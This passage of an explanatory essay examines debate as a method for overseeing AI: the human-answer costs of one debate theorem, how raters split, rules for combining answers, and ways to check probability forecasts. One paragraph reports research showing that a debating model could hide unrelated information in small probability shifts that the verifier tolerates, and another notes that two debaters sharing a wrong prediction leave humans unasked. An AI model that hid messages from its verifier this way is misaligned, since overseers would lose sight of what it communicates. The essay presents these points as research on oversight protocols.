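For K = 1, measuring a share that precisely takes about 19.9 million human answers to a single question, since d is 150 and the number of answers, r, is 192 × 150² × log 100. By comparison, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a model in which about 20 queries are enough for an input of a million bits, but the judge's checks involve no chance and the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper lists how human value judgements affect the number of queries needed as an open problem.

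Most of the 20 million answers are needed only because Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote their proof to get round numbers rather than small ones. To bound A's chance of winning with a false claim, they start from the 1/3 that the definition of M allows and add 1/150 for errors too small to catch, 1/25 for the verifier's sampling errors and the cases where B misses a large error, and 1/50 for B's mistakes over the whole run, which gives exactly 2/5. With d = 20K instead of 150K, the same sum gives 0.44, and the corresponding bound for an honest A is 0.59. The two bounds hardly change, but the number of answers falls by a factor of 56, to about 354,000.

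The factor of 192 can also be reduced. It comes from a version of the Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality, a similar bound, gives the same guarantee with a factor of 32 instead. Together the two changes reduce the 20 million to about 59,000.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The Lean version uses different constants, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust those. It also takes the coin flips from an outside source instead of from the two models. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the project's page in the Lean package index Reservoir, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and counts only oracle queries toward running time.

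By contrast, the dependence on K² would remain even with better constants. A can shift the verdict noticeably by skewing every probability by about 1/K. The verifier examines only one step, so it has to detect an error of about 1/K there, and estimating a share to within 1/K takes on the order of K² answers.

Whether the protocol is worth using still depends on the constants. For the contract with 101 lawyers per question, settling one dispute takes about 210 million answers with the original constants and about 620,000 with the smaller ones. The whole procedure would need 8.1 million answers without any debate.

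### A panel of 101 raters

K depends on how people would answer as well as on how M combines the answers. For example, suppose M puts one question to 101 raters and outputs the majority answer. If a share p of the population would say yes, M outputs yes with probability f(p), the chance that at least 51 of 101 independently drawn raters say yes. K is then the steepest slope of any straight line from (p, f(p)) to another point on the graph of f.

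At p = 0.55, the panel says yes with probability 0.844. If the true share were 0.475, that probability would be 0.307. The probability changes by 0.537 when the share changes by 0.075, a ratio of about 7.2. No other share gives a larger ratio, so K is about 7.2. At p = 0.9, the panel is almost certain to say yes, and the share would have to drop below one half before the panel became likely to say no. The ratio is largest when the comparison is with a share of about 0.415, which makes K about 2.

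| Share of raters who would say yes | Chance that the panel says yes | K | Answers needed to settle one dispute (original constants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 8.0 | 1.3 billion |
| 55% | 84% | 7.2 | 1.0 billion |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 3.4 | 230 million |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 2.0 | 78 million |

The last column matters when a vote of 101 people is part of a much longer procedure, as in the contract. Nobody would use a debate to replace just one such vote.

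The difference between clear and contested questions is even larger than the figures for K suggest. The definition compares O with every other oracle, but the proof uses it only for oracles within 1/d of O. At 90 percent, errors that small make almost no difference to the panel's output. Limiting the condition to small errors would allow d = 4 there, which would reduce the number of answers from 78 million to about 14,000 with the other constants unchanged. At 55 percent it would save only about half of the answers, and at an even split it would save none.

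When people are evenly split on a question, p(x) is one half, which lies in the gap between 1/3 and 2/3, so M does not decide the question and the theorem gives no guarantee. With a panel of 101, p(x) falls in this gap whenever between about 48 and 52 percent of people would say yes.

A bigger panel narrows the gap. With 10,001 raters, the gap covers only shares between about 49.8 and 50.2 percent. But a bigger panel is also more sensitive near an even split, where K is about √(2n/π) for n raters, or 8 for 101 raters and 80 for 10,001. K² there grows in proportion to n, so the debate saves nothing over asking everyone. Away from an even split, K levels off at 1 divided by the distance from one half as the panel grows. This limit is 20 at 55 percent and 2.5 at 90 percent.

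The guarantee therefore weakens as a question becomes more contested. Settling a dispute takes more answers, until the question falls into the gap and has no guarantee. The guarantee is strongest where people nearly agree, but there an overseer could also learn the majority view by asking a few of them. Debate adds the ability to check a procedure that contains thousands of such questions.

The paper's definition also takes the worst case over all inputs. If the same M handles both clear and contested questions, the contested ones determine K for the clear ones too. The Lean version avoids this by defining K for one input at a time, as the table does.

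A later result suggests that other protocols can have the same weakness. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) assume fixed human answers and consider a claim that counts as true if most published papers support it. Suppose Alice states that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, she must have wrongly counted at least a sixth of all the papers as support, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of finding an error when he checks one of her supporting papers at random. If she states that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one miscounted paper is enough to make it false, so Bob has to check all 50.

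Under their rules, Alice loses if Bob shows that her argument is this sensitive. They regard this as a natural restriction on arguments that rest on fuzzy human judgement. They also prove that, for problems that split into subclaims in this way, no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better than theirs. But the rule favours Bob on a close question, even though 50 of the 99 papers may really support the claim.

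### What the model takes for granted

The theorem requires independent answers, both in the verifier's sample and inside M. Twenty million raters give much less information than twenty million independent ones would if they tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because they all learned about a subject from the same source. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post about a related protocol, calculates that if any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.01, no number of raters gives more information than 100 independent ones would. A sample of 100 estimates a share to within about ten percentage points, but the protocol needs accuracy to within a small fraction of one point.

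Independence means that each of M's queries goes to a new person. In the example of the father who reads his daughter's diary, suppose half the population thinks privacy matters more and the other half thinks safety does. If M's queries are "Does privacy matter more?" and "Does safety matter more?", every person would say yes to exactly one. With independent draws, both answers are yes in a quarter of runs and no in another quarter, so half of the runs combine answers that no single person would give. A designer who notices this problem can avoid it by having M use only one of the questions.

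The probabilities must also be fixed, so the models must not be able to change how people would answer. The protocol gives some protection because the raters see only the disputed query and not the debate. But in practice, the query may contain material that A selected. In the caffeine review, A lists text from each study to justify including or excluding it, and raters may judge a study differently depending on which passage they see.

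Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a model could also use this protocol to convey information about something unrelated to the question. The verifier tolerates small errors, so A can encode the information in slight shifts in its probabilities without losing. Each step conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. This does not contradict Theorem 6.2, because the verdict can be correct throughout. They propose an additional check for errors that persist in one direction across many steps, which requires more work from the verifier.

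The hardest assumption to meet seems to be that the models can predict human answers. An honest A has to state each probability to within 1/(8d), which for K = 1 is less than a tenth of a percentage point. In the proof, A does this by averaging simulated human answers. For a procedure of a million steps, this takes about 80 million simulated answers per step, and they help only if the simulation is accurate. With d = 20K, A may be off by about 0.6 of a percentage point, which is still a very small margin for predicting how people will judge an unfamiliar study.

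If A honestly predicts 74 percent and the true figure is 75, B can object and win, and the guarantee for honest models fails. If A and B instead make the same wrong prediction, B has no reason to object and nobody asks a human. During training, B's objections go to actual raters, so both models can learn from their mistakes. Once the models are in use, Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend the debate to run without human answers, and the user trusts A's output unless B objects. They acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can simulate people, and they ask whether an approximately correct prediction could be enough.

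Finally, the theorem covers only arguments that can be written out in full, in steps that a person can judge. The text may be too long for anyone to read in practice, but its length can grow only polynomially with the length of the question. The caffeine review qualifies because A can write down which studies it found and why it kept or dropped each one. Suppose A instead correctly sensed that caffeine helps, from patterns in the same studies that it could not put into words. B would then have no step to dispute and no question to send to the raters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can be extended to such cases while keeping the honest model's work manageable.

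## What does a split among human judges mean, and can a protocol report it?

If 55 percent of a large population would answer yes to an overseer's yes-or-no question, the stochastic oracle contains only the probability 0.55. At least three different situations can produce that number.

Raters may split because some of them are careless. Suppose the question is whether a 40-page contract gives a termination date, and it does. One rater in ten looks for the date and says yes. The rest skim and guess, and half of them say yes, so 55 percent of all raters say yes. The question has a right answer, and the other 45 percent got it wrong.

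The raters may also share an uncertainty. If they are asked whether it will rain on Saturday and have all seen the same forecast, each may put the chance near one half, with 55 percent of them slightly above it and the rest slightly below. They then split between yes and no even though they hardly disagree about the chance of rain.

Or the population may contain groups that firmly disagree. For example, 55 percent may say it is wrong for the father to read his daughter's diary because they put privacy first, while 45 percent say it isn't because they put safety first. The tank of snails could split people in the same way if 55 percent take "pet" to mean any animal kept for pleasure and the rest think only of cats and dogs.

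More careful raters would settle the question about the contract, and a probability would answer the one about rain, but neither would help with the diary. An overseer could tell the contract case from the diary case by asking the same people again a week later, because those who guessed would often change their answers. The formal model does not allow this, because the oracle does not record who answered. The debate theorem therefore gives the same guarantee in all three cases. M can include further questions, such as how sure the rater is, but only if its designer thought of them.

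### What is a larger panel more likely to be right about?

The usual argument for asking more people goes back to the first jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version. Suppose one of two alternatives is correct, and each voter independently has the same probability, above one half, of choosing it. The probability that the majority is correct then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes) and approaches 1. If each voter is right 55 percent of the time, a majority of 1,001 voters is right 99.9 percent of the time.

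This helps with the contract question. The same arithmetic applies to the diary question, where a panel of 1,001 has a 99.9 percent chance of siding with the 55 percent who put privacy first, but there the verdict only shows which group is larger. In a town where 55 percent put safety first, a panel of the same size would reach the opposite verdict just as reliably.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. Some critics object that political choices often have no correct answer, because they concern values or preferences. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that this may depend on how the question is worded. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union collects preferences, whereas asking whether membership is "better for the UK" seems to ask about a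 fact. The 2016 referendum asked what the UK "should" do, which could be either, depending on how one reads "should" and on one's view of ethics. An overseer who writes the queries for M must also choose among such wordings, and the oracle will return a share of yes answers for any of them.

*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes pooling the answers of several raters and giving more weight to confident ones. It assumes that the outputs under review have "some in-theory knowable ground truth quality". Without a ground truth, confidence is not evidence of anything, so weighting by it is hard to justify. If people who put safety first happen to be surer of themselves, the weighting could turn their 45 percent into a majority.

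Even when a question has a right answer, a large panel may not find it. Suppose the evidence is good for 80 percent of questions, where each judge is right 70 percent of the time, and misleading for the other 20 percent, where each is right 30 percent of the time. A single judge is then right 62 percent of the time. A very large panel is right about nearly all the questions with good evidence and wrong about nearly all the others, so it is right about 80 percent of the time, and adding more judges does not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove more generally that larger groups do better if judges are competent more often than not, but that their reliability levels off below 1.

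### What splits look like when researchers examine them

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Researchers who built datasets for this task usually assumed that each item had one correct label and took a majority vote to find it.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested that assumption. They asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 sentence pairs, using a slider to indicate how likely the second sentence was to be true given the first. After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. If people differed only through carelessness, the ratings for a pair should form a single hump around the true answer. Most pairs fit this pattern, but for 20 percent of them, the best-fitting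 curve had a second hump that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Curves with extra humps also tended to better predict ratings left out of the fitting.

They also tested whether raters disagreed because they had too little context. In a separate set of items, some raters compared two words, others two sentences, and others a whole paragraph with a sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56 as the context grew. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which may explain part of the increase. But the ratings also tended more strongly to form separate humps for sentences and paragraphs than for single words, which tiredness alone should not cause.

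In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. They chose 3,113 of these items because only three of the original five raters had agreed on a label. A three-to-two split among five raters can become near-agreement or an even split among 100. One item asks whether a woman on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music. Three of the original five raters said that this follows, but 93 of the 100 new ones said that it may or may not be true. Another asks whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", and the new raters split 50 to 50. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Nie and colleagues kept testing the raters on items with a near-unanimous answer and removed those who did badly.

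An even split could still mean shared uncertainty or different readings, a distinction Jiang and de Marneffe draw in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022). People may be unsure about the state of the world, or they may each be sure but interpret the sentence differently, for instance by assuming different times. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that sliders and written explanations could show which it is. Two studies from 2026 used these methods and found one case of each.

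Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, used inferences that were likely or unlikely rather than certain, such as "there was an accident on the highway, so traffic was worse than usual." Between 25 and 30 people rated each of 210 inferences from 0 to 100. The ratings varied a lot, especially for items in the middle of the scale, but a statistical test found no clear sign of a second peak in the ratings for any item. With so few ratings per item, the test could miss a small dissenting group. Still, the pattern looks like the example of rain on Saturday. The average ratings were also reproducible, with a correlation of 0.98 between the original averages and those from 30 new people who rated 30 of the items.

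Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found something closer to the snails. Five people labelled each of 225 items twice, first from a written description of a scene and later from the photograph it described. Each time they gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For the written version, their average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two. People who are guessing should be less confident than that, so Riedler and colleagues suggest that such splits can reflect competing interpretations that people hold with confidence. The drop of 0.7 points suggests that doubt also contributes.

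Compared with the description, the photograph reduced disagreement on 63 items and increased it on 85, with no clear effect overall. Matching labels could also hide a change in reasons. Riedler and colleagues compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement changed, and in 157 of them the same person had kept the label but changed the reason.

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, tested whether words such as "not", "most" and "only", which make inferences harder to follow, could explain disagreement on the 3,113 low-agreement items. This kind of structure explained only a few percent of the variation between items and could not pick out the ones on which people disagreed most, so an overseer could not rely on it to recognise contested questions.

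Inference about photographs and traffic is very different from judging whether a model behaved well. The human preference data that developers use to train models are closer to that task, and much of the disagreement in them also seems to be real rather than error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a study of two preference datasets in which more than 30 percent of the examples contained disagreement, and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure error.

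### Choosing a rule for combining answers

If a split reflects different values, someone has to decide how to combine them, and developers often do so without noticing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when a developer collects comparisons of the form "response a is better than response b" from many people and fits a single score to each response. They call anything that affects the comparisons but is missing from the data "hidden context". This includes the rater's identity, standards and mistakes.

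Given unlimited data in which every pair of responses comes up equally often, the usual fitting method provably ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

Suppose 100 raters compare three pieces of advice for the father who is worried about his daughter: leave the diary alone, ask her to show it to him, or read it in secret. The 55 raters who put privacy first rank them in that order. The 45 who put safety first prefer asking her, then reading it in secret, then leaving it alone.

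| Advice | Preferred to "leave it" | Preferred to "ask her" | Preferred to "read it" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Ask her | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Read it in secret | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A majority prefers leaving the diary alone to each of the other options, but asking her has the highest average, so the trained model would recommend asking her. If the developer had never included the option of reading it in secret, which nobody ranks first, leaving it alone would have won by 55 to 45.

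Asking may well be the better advice, because every rater ranks it first or second. But majority rule and the Borda count are both reasonable, and the raters' answers don't determine which to use. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, any rule that combines individual rankings into a collective one and always respects unanimous preferences either lets irrelevant options sometimes affect the result or gives one person all the power.

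Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 55 raters who put privacy first pretend to prefer reading the diary to asking, the average for asking falls from 72.5 to 45 percent, and leaving the diary alone wins. The stochastic oracle doesn't model this incentive, because its probabilities don't depend on what M does with the answers.

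Comparisons also don't show how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students about college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant is a 1-point inconvenience for each of 80 richer students and a 100-point benefit for each of 20 poorer students. Mentioning it then does far more good than harm, but 80 of the 100 students prefer an answer that leaves it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover the average benefit. They also warn against simply giving more weight to strong preferences, because catering to people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

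Some researchers would rather keep the disagreement than choose a rule. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want models to predict the full distribution of human judgements. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (the German word means "an end in itself") argues that treating all disagreement as error hides the range of values that preference data could capture. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that learns a range of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, with no labels showing which criterion had been used. In one version, the visible text accounted for 53 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 percent when they trained on each half separately, which showed that the combined data lacked relevant information.

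A distribution of judgments does not show what the hidden context was. It may be a difference in values or only a common mistake. The distribution also does not settle what to do. A chatbot that matched the distribution of the raters' first choices would tell 55 percent of fathers to leave the diary alone and 45 percent to ask, although their situations are the same. It could instead describe both views and let the father decide, but a system that has to act on its own still needs a rule for choosing.

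The debate protocol at least makes this choice visible, because the definition of M must include how the answers are combined. The theorem holds for majority rule, the Borda count or any other rule, as long as the Lipschitz condition is met, and gives no reason to prefer one of them.

### The price of a certified "contested"

An overseer might prefer a third verdict, "contested", to a forced yes or no. For a single question, the overseer can easily measure the split without a debate by polling a random sample of about 385 people. This estimates the share who would say yes to within five percentage points, 19 times in 20.

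Reporting a split is harder when the verdict comes from a long procedure such as the caffeine review. The debate theorem covers only cases where the procedure's chance of yes, p(x), is above 2/3 or below 1/3. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not say what resources it would take to certify p(x) to within a margin γ, but we can derive an estimate from their theorem as follows.

1. Choose a threshold, such as 60 percent, and a margin γ, such as 0.05. The debate should give the right verdict whenever p(x) is at least γ above or below the threshold.
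2. Replace M with a new procedure, M′, which runs M about 1/γ² times and outputs yes if the share of runs that end in yes is above the threshold. With γ = 0.05 this takes 400 runs. If p(x) is five points from the threshold, M′ is right about 98 percent of the time.
3. M′ reacts more strongly than M to small errors in the oracle. As with the panel of 101 raters, taking a vote over n runs multiplies the Lipschitz constant by about √(2n/π). For 400 runs that is a factor of 16, and in general it is close to 1/γ.
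4. The number of human answers in the theorem grows with the square of the Lipschitz constant, so certifying the share to within γ multiplies it by about 1/γ², or 400 for γ = 0.05.

The 400 is rounded. Squaring 16 gives about 255, and accepting less certainty in the second step would reduce it further. But for any fixed level of certainty, halving the margin means the debate needs about four times as many answers. With K = 1, multiplying by 400 raises the original 20 million answers to 8 billion, and raises the 59,000 answers that tighter constants would allow to about 24 million. An overseer who carried out M in full, without a debate, would also have to run it about 400 times, so debate remains worthwhile for roughly the same procedures as before.

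Two such tests let the debate return three verdicts: "yes" if p(x) is above 60 percent, "no" if it is below 40 percent, and "contested" otherwise. This replaces the gap in which the theorem guarantees nothing with two narrower ones. With a margin of five points, the debate could return "no" or "contested" when p(x) is between 35 and 45 percent, and "contested" or "yes" when it is between 55 and 65 percent. It would reliably return "contested" only between 45 and 55 percent.

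The overseer can find out which steps are contested without collecting extra human answers, because model A already outputs a share for every human judgement in the run. If B is honest and lets the run finish, then with K = 1 there is at least a 98 percent chance that every share is accurate to within half a percentage point. This follows from a step in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof. The protocol then outputs a single bit, but the overseer could keep the shares and list every step on which people are nearly evenly split. In the caffeine review, a reader could see that the result depends on a study that about half of the raters would have excluded. The list would not show how contested the final result is.

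Either method relies on models that can predict how people will split, and these predictions may be least accurate for contested questions. Kamath and colleagues also gave their 210 inferences to eight reasoning models released in 2025, 30 times each. The models' ratings were close to the human ones for very likely and very unlikely items but much further off in the middle of the scale, and almost never varied as much as people's did. Kamath and colleagues asked the models for their own estimates, not for a prediction of how people would answer, so this doesn't directly test what a debater has to do. Newer models, or models trained in debates, may also do better.

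A certified 55 percent can still mean any of the three things. To find out which, M would have to query the raters about something else, such as how confident they are or whether a careful person who knew all the facts could disagree with them. Anyone who had found the contract's termination date would answer no to the last question, while many people would probably answer yes about the diary.

### What holds on every reasonable reading

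Another approach is to accept only conclusions that hold however one settles the disagreement. Philosophers apply this idea, called supervaluation, to vague words. A sentence counts as true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise.

The lease that forbids pets might have two acceptable readings, one covering every animal people keep for pleasure and one covering only animals that roam the home. "The tenant may keep a dog" is false on both. "The tenant may keep snails" is false on the first and true on the second, so it is neither true nor false. But if another clause requires the landlord's permission for any tank that holds more than 50 litres, "the tenant may not keep snails in a 100-litre tank without permission" is true on both readings, so it can be judged without deciding whether snails are pets.

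Debate suits this standard well because the number of answers it needs from humans doesn't grow with the number of readings. If A claims that a conclusion holds on every reading, B names one reading to dispute, and they debate only that one. If A claims that the question is contested, A names one reading that leads to yes and another that leads to no, and B can dispute either.

A vote and supervaluation can give different results. If 95 percent of people would say yes and the other 5 percent have a reasonable reading on which the answer is no, a vote returns "yes" but supervaluation returns "contested". If the 5 percent were careless, supervaluation ignores their answers. Supervaluation can also show what people agree on when a vote would show only which option won. All 100 raters prefer asking the daughter to reading her diary in secret, so that conclusion holds whether one puts privacy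 or safety first, although the choice between asking and leaving it alone remains contested.

The difficulty is deciding which readings are reasonable. B has an incentive to propose a far-fetched one, such as reading "pet" to include houseplants. M can ask the raters whether a reading is reasonable, but they may split on that too. If M admits every reading that anyone defends, few interesting conclusions remain, but if it admits only the most popular one, the method becomes majority rule.

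### When the decision cannot wait

Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, expect people to disagree about which actions are good even at reflective equilibrium. They suggest that a system that recognises such a disagreement should either choose an action that is "reasonable regardless of the disagreement" or do nothing for the time being and return the question to people for further deliberation. They admit that inaction may not be best but hope that it is safe, since it leaves the world as it would be without a powerful AI system.

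They raise the objection that a driver whose brakes fail may not know whether to steer left or right around an obstacle, but has to choose immediately. They answer that for long-term safety a safe fallback usually exists, and that a potentially catastrophic decision can usually wait for more data.

This seems right for a decision such as whether to release a new chemical into a river, where waiting keeps both options open. It is less convincing when one side of the dispute wants what inaction brings about. If the father follows the system's advice to wait while people deliberate, he leaves the diary alone, which is what the people who put privacy first wanted, so they have no reason to hurry the deliberation. The comparison with a world without AI also gets weaker once people depend on a system. If a hospital has let a model decide which patients to see first and has reassigned the nurses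 who used to do it, patients are left waiting when the model pauses for people to deliberate, whereas before, the nurses would have decided.

For such cases M needs a default chosen in advance. One possible default is to prefer the option that is easier to reverse. That would stop the father from reading the diary today, because reading it can't be undone and he could still read it tomorrow. This default would be wrong if the missed lunches were the first sign of a serious illness.

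## How can a probability be checked when no outcome will ever settle it?

When people disagree about whether it will rain on Saturday, a probability is a better answer than a vote. But an overseer who accepts probabilities must be able to tell good ones from bad ones, and how hard that is depends on when the outcome is known, if ever. We will know by Saturday night whether it rained. A forecast that a river will flood a town before 2050 can also be checked, but perhaps decades too late to train or test the model that made it. Other claims can never be checked against an outcome. If a patient died after taking one of two drugs, nobody will ever observe whether she would have survived on the other.

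### What would make a single probability wrong?

If a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain and it rains, that doesn't make the forecast wrong. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent.

In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) ask what a probability can mean for something that happens only once, such as whether a particular cancer patient lives for five years. One interpretation sorts patients into types, so that "30 percent" means that 30 in 100 patients of her type survive. This works if the forecast uses only her age and the shape of her tumour. If it also uses her whole genome, she is the only patient of her type, and the share who survive is either 0 or 100 percent. Another interpretation is that each patient has a true probability and the outcome is a random draw from it. But outcomes alone can't show whether the true probabilities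 are numbers like 30 percent or whether each outcome was certain all along and we lacked the information to predict it.

We can still test whether a forecaster's probabilities, taken together, fit what happens. A probability is then wrong if someone with the same information and limited time could show that it doesn't fit.

### When the outcome arrives in time

For questions that resolve, a developer can score each forecast. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain scores 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance is 30 percent and reports this expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 50 percent would raise the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 0 would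 raise it to 0.30. In general, someone who believes p and reports q expects a score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest when q equals p.

A scoring rule is called proper if an honest report gives the best expected score. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the developer used the plain difference instead of its square, an honest report of 30 percent would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and a report of 0 would have one of 0.30, so training would teach the model to round its forecasts to 0 or 100 percent. Another proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

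Calibration is a different test. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days to which she gives a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a dry day. A second forecaster, who uses a barometer, says 90 percent on the quarter of days when the pressure is falling and 10 percent on the others, and it rains at those rates. She is also calibrated, but her average Brier score is better, at 0.09 compared with 0.21 for the first forecaster.

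Dwork and colleagues propose a stricter test. Suppose a medical board receives patients' files, each with an outcome attached. The outcomes are either real or simulated by a computer that flips a coin weighted by the predictor's probability for that patient. A predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test A in some chosen class,

|P[A accepts a file with its real outcome] − P[A accepts a file with its simulated outcome]| ≤ ε.

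The forecaster who always says 30 percent fails a simple version of the test, in which A accepts a day if the pressure was falling and it rained. A accepts 22.5 percent of real days but only 7.5 percent of days with weather simulated from the forecasts.

The class of tests matters because it limits what the board can detect. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation can tell from the files which are which. A predictor that gives everyone 50 percent passes every feasible test. Each patient's true probability is either 0 or 100 percent, so the prediction is wrong for all of them, but no feasible predictor could do better. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea in a debate, where the opponent must be unable to distinguish one model's probabilities for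 a set of claims from the truth.

Dwork and colleagues define four levels of the test, each giving the board more access. At the first, the board sees only the files and outcomes. At the second it also sees the predictions for those patients, at the third it can query the predictor about other patients, and at the fourth it can read the predictor's code. The second level is nearly equivalent to multi-calibration, which requires the predictor to be calibrated within each of many groups of patients as well as overall. A predictor only slightly more complex than the tests can pass the first two levels. For the last two, Dwork and colleagues prove under plausible assumptions that the predictor sometimes has to be far more complex than the tests. They take this as a reason to let auditors query the risk-scoring algorithms that courts use, because a record of past predictions supports only the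 weaker tests.

All of these methods need real outcomes. A developer can use old questions, but the answers may be in the model's training data, and some new kinds of question have no past cases to learn from.

### Forecasts that lose money whatever happens

Even without an outcome, an overseer can check whether a model's forecasts fit together. Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this in 2023 for models whose answers people can't verify. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, apply ten rules to sets of related questions, including these four:

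| Rule | What it requires | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of a flood and of no flood add up to 100% | Flood 50%, no flood 60% |
| Consequence | A flood that destroys the bridge is no more likely than a flood | Flood 20%, flood that destroys the bridge 25% |
| Conditional | The chance of a storm, times the chance of a flood given a storm, equals the chance of both | Storm 50%, flood given a storm 40%, both 30% |
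| Expected evidence | The overall chance of a flood is the average of its chances with and without a storm, weighted by how likely the storm is | Storm 50%, flood 40% with a storm and 10% without, flood 35% overall |

A forecaster who bets at odds that break such a rule can be made to lose money. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60 percent chance of winning the same presidential election. At those odds, the forecaster would pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the Democrats win, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if the Republicans win. The two tickets cost $1.20 and pay out at most a dollar, so the forecaster loses at least 20 cents whoever wins. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a finite set of forecasts is open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability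 distribution agrees with all of them.

The argument doesn't depend on the outcome, because the loss is certain whichever outcome occurs. It therefore also applies to the patient and her two drugs, even though nobody could settle a bet about her.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) used the theorem to measure how inconsistent models' probabilities are. They asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock and computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. One model gave a 40 percent chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33 percent for the range next to it, and 81.67 percent for the two ranges together, although the first two add up to only 78.33 percent. A bettor who staked a third of a dollar on each of the three forecasts would be guaranteed a profit of 1.1 cents.

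The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least. The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The average profit rose when Andrews and Sarkar added questions that linked two stocks or several days, and when they gave the model a news headline about the company. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit about tenfold.

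Recent models follow simple consistency rules better than complicated ones. Paleka and colleagues found that on 58 percent of questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule at least as badly as someone who gives 50 percent to an event and 60 percent to its opposite. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five newer models rated a combination of events more likely than one of its parts in at most 10 percent of cases. But when a factor in the question grew gradually stronger, the same models' forecasts moved the wrong way in 28 to 33 percent of cases. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that consistency sometimes falls as models get larger.

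*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models' probability estimates agree with each other when they depend on an unknown fact. For example, a model sees a news source's past record and estimates the chance that the source's latest claim is true. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that the source is careful, the chance that the claim is true if the source is careful, and the chance that the claim is true if the source is careless. Combining the last three estimates should reproduce the first. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct and combined estimates differed by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Some other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Models that wrote longer reasoning were not more coherent.

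Potash's questions had known answers, so he could also compare coherence with accuracy. In all seven models, larger gaps between the direct and combined estimates went with larger errors. This is partly arithmetic, since two different answers to one question can't both be right. An overseer can use a large gap as a warning without knowing the answer, but the gap doesn't show which estimate is off. It was more often the direct estimate for Gemini and the combined one for Claude Haiku 5.5.

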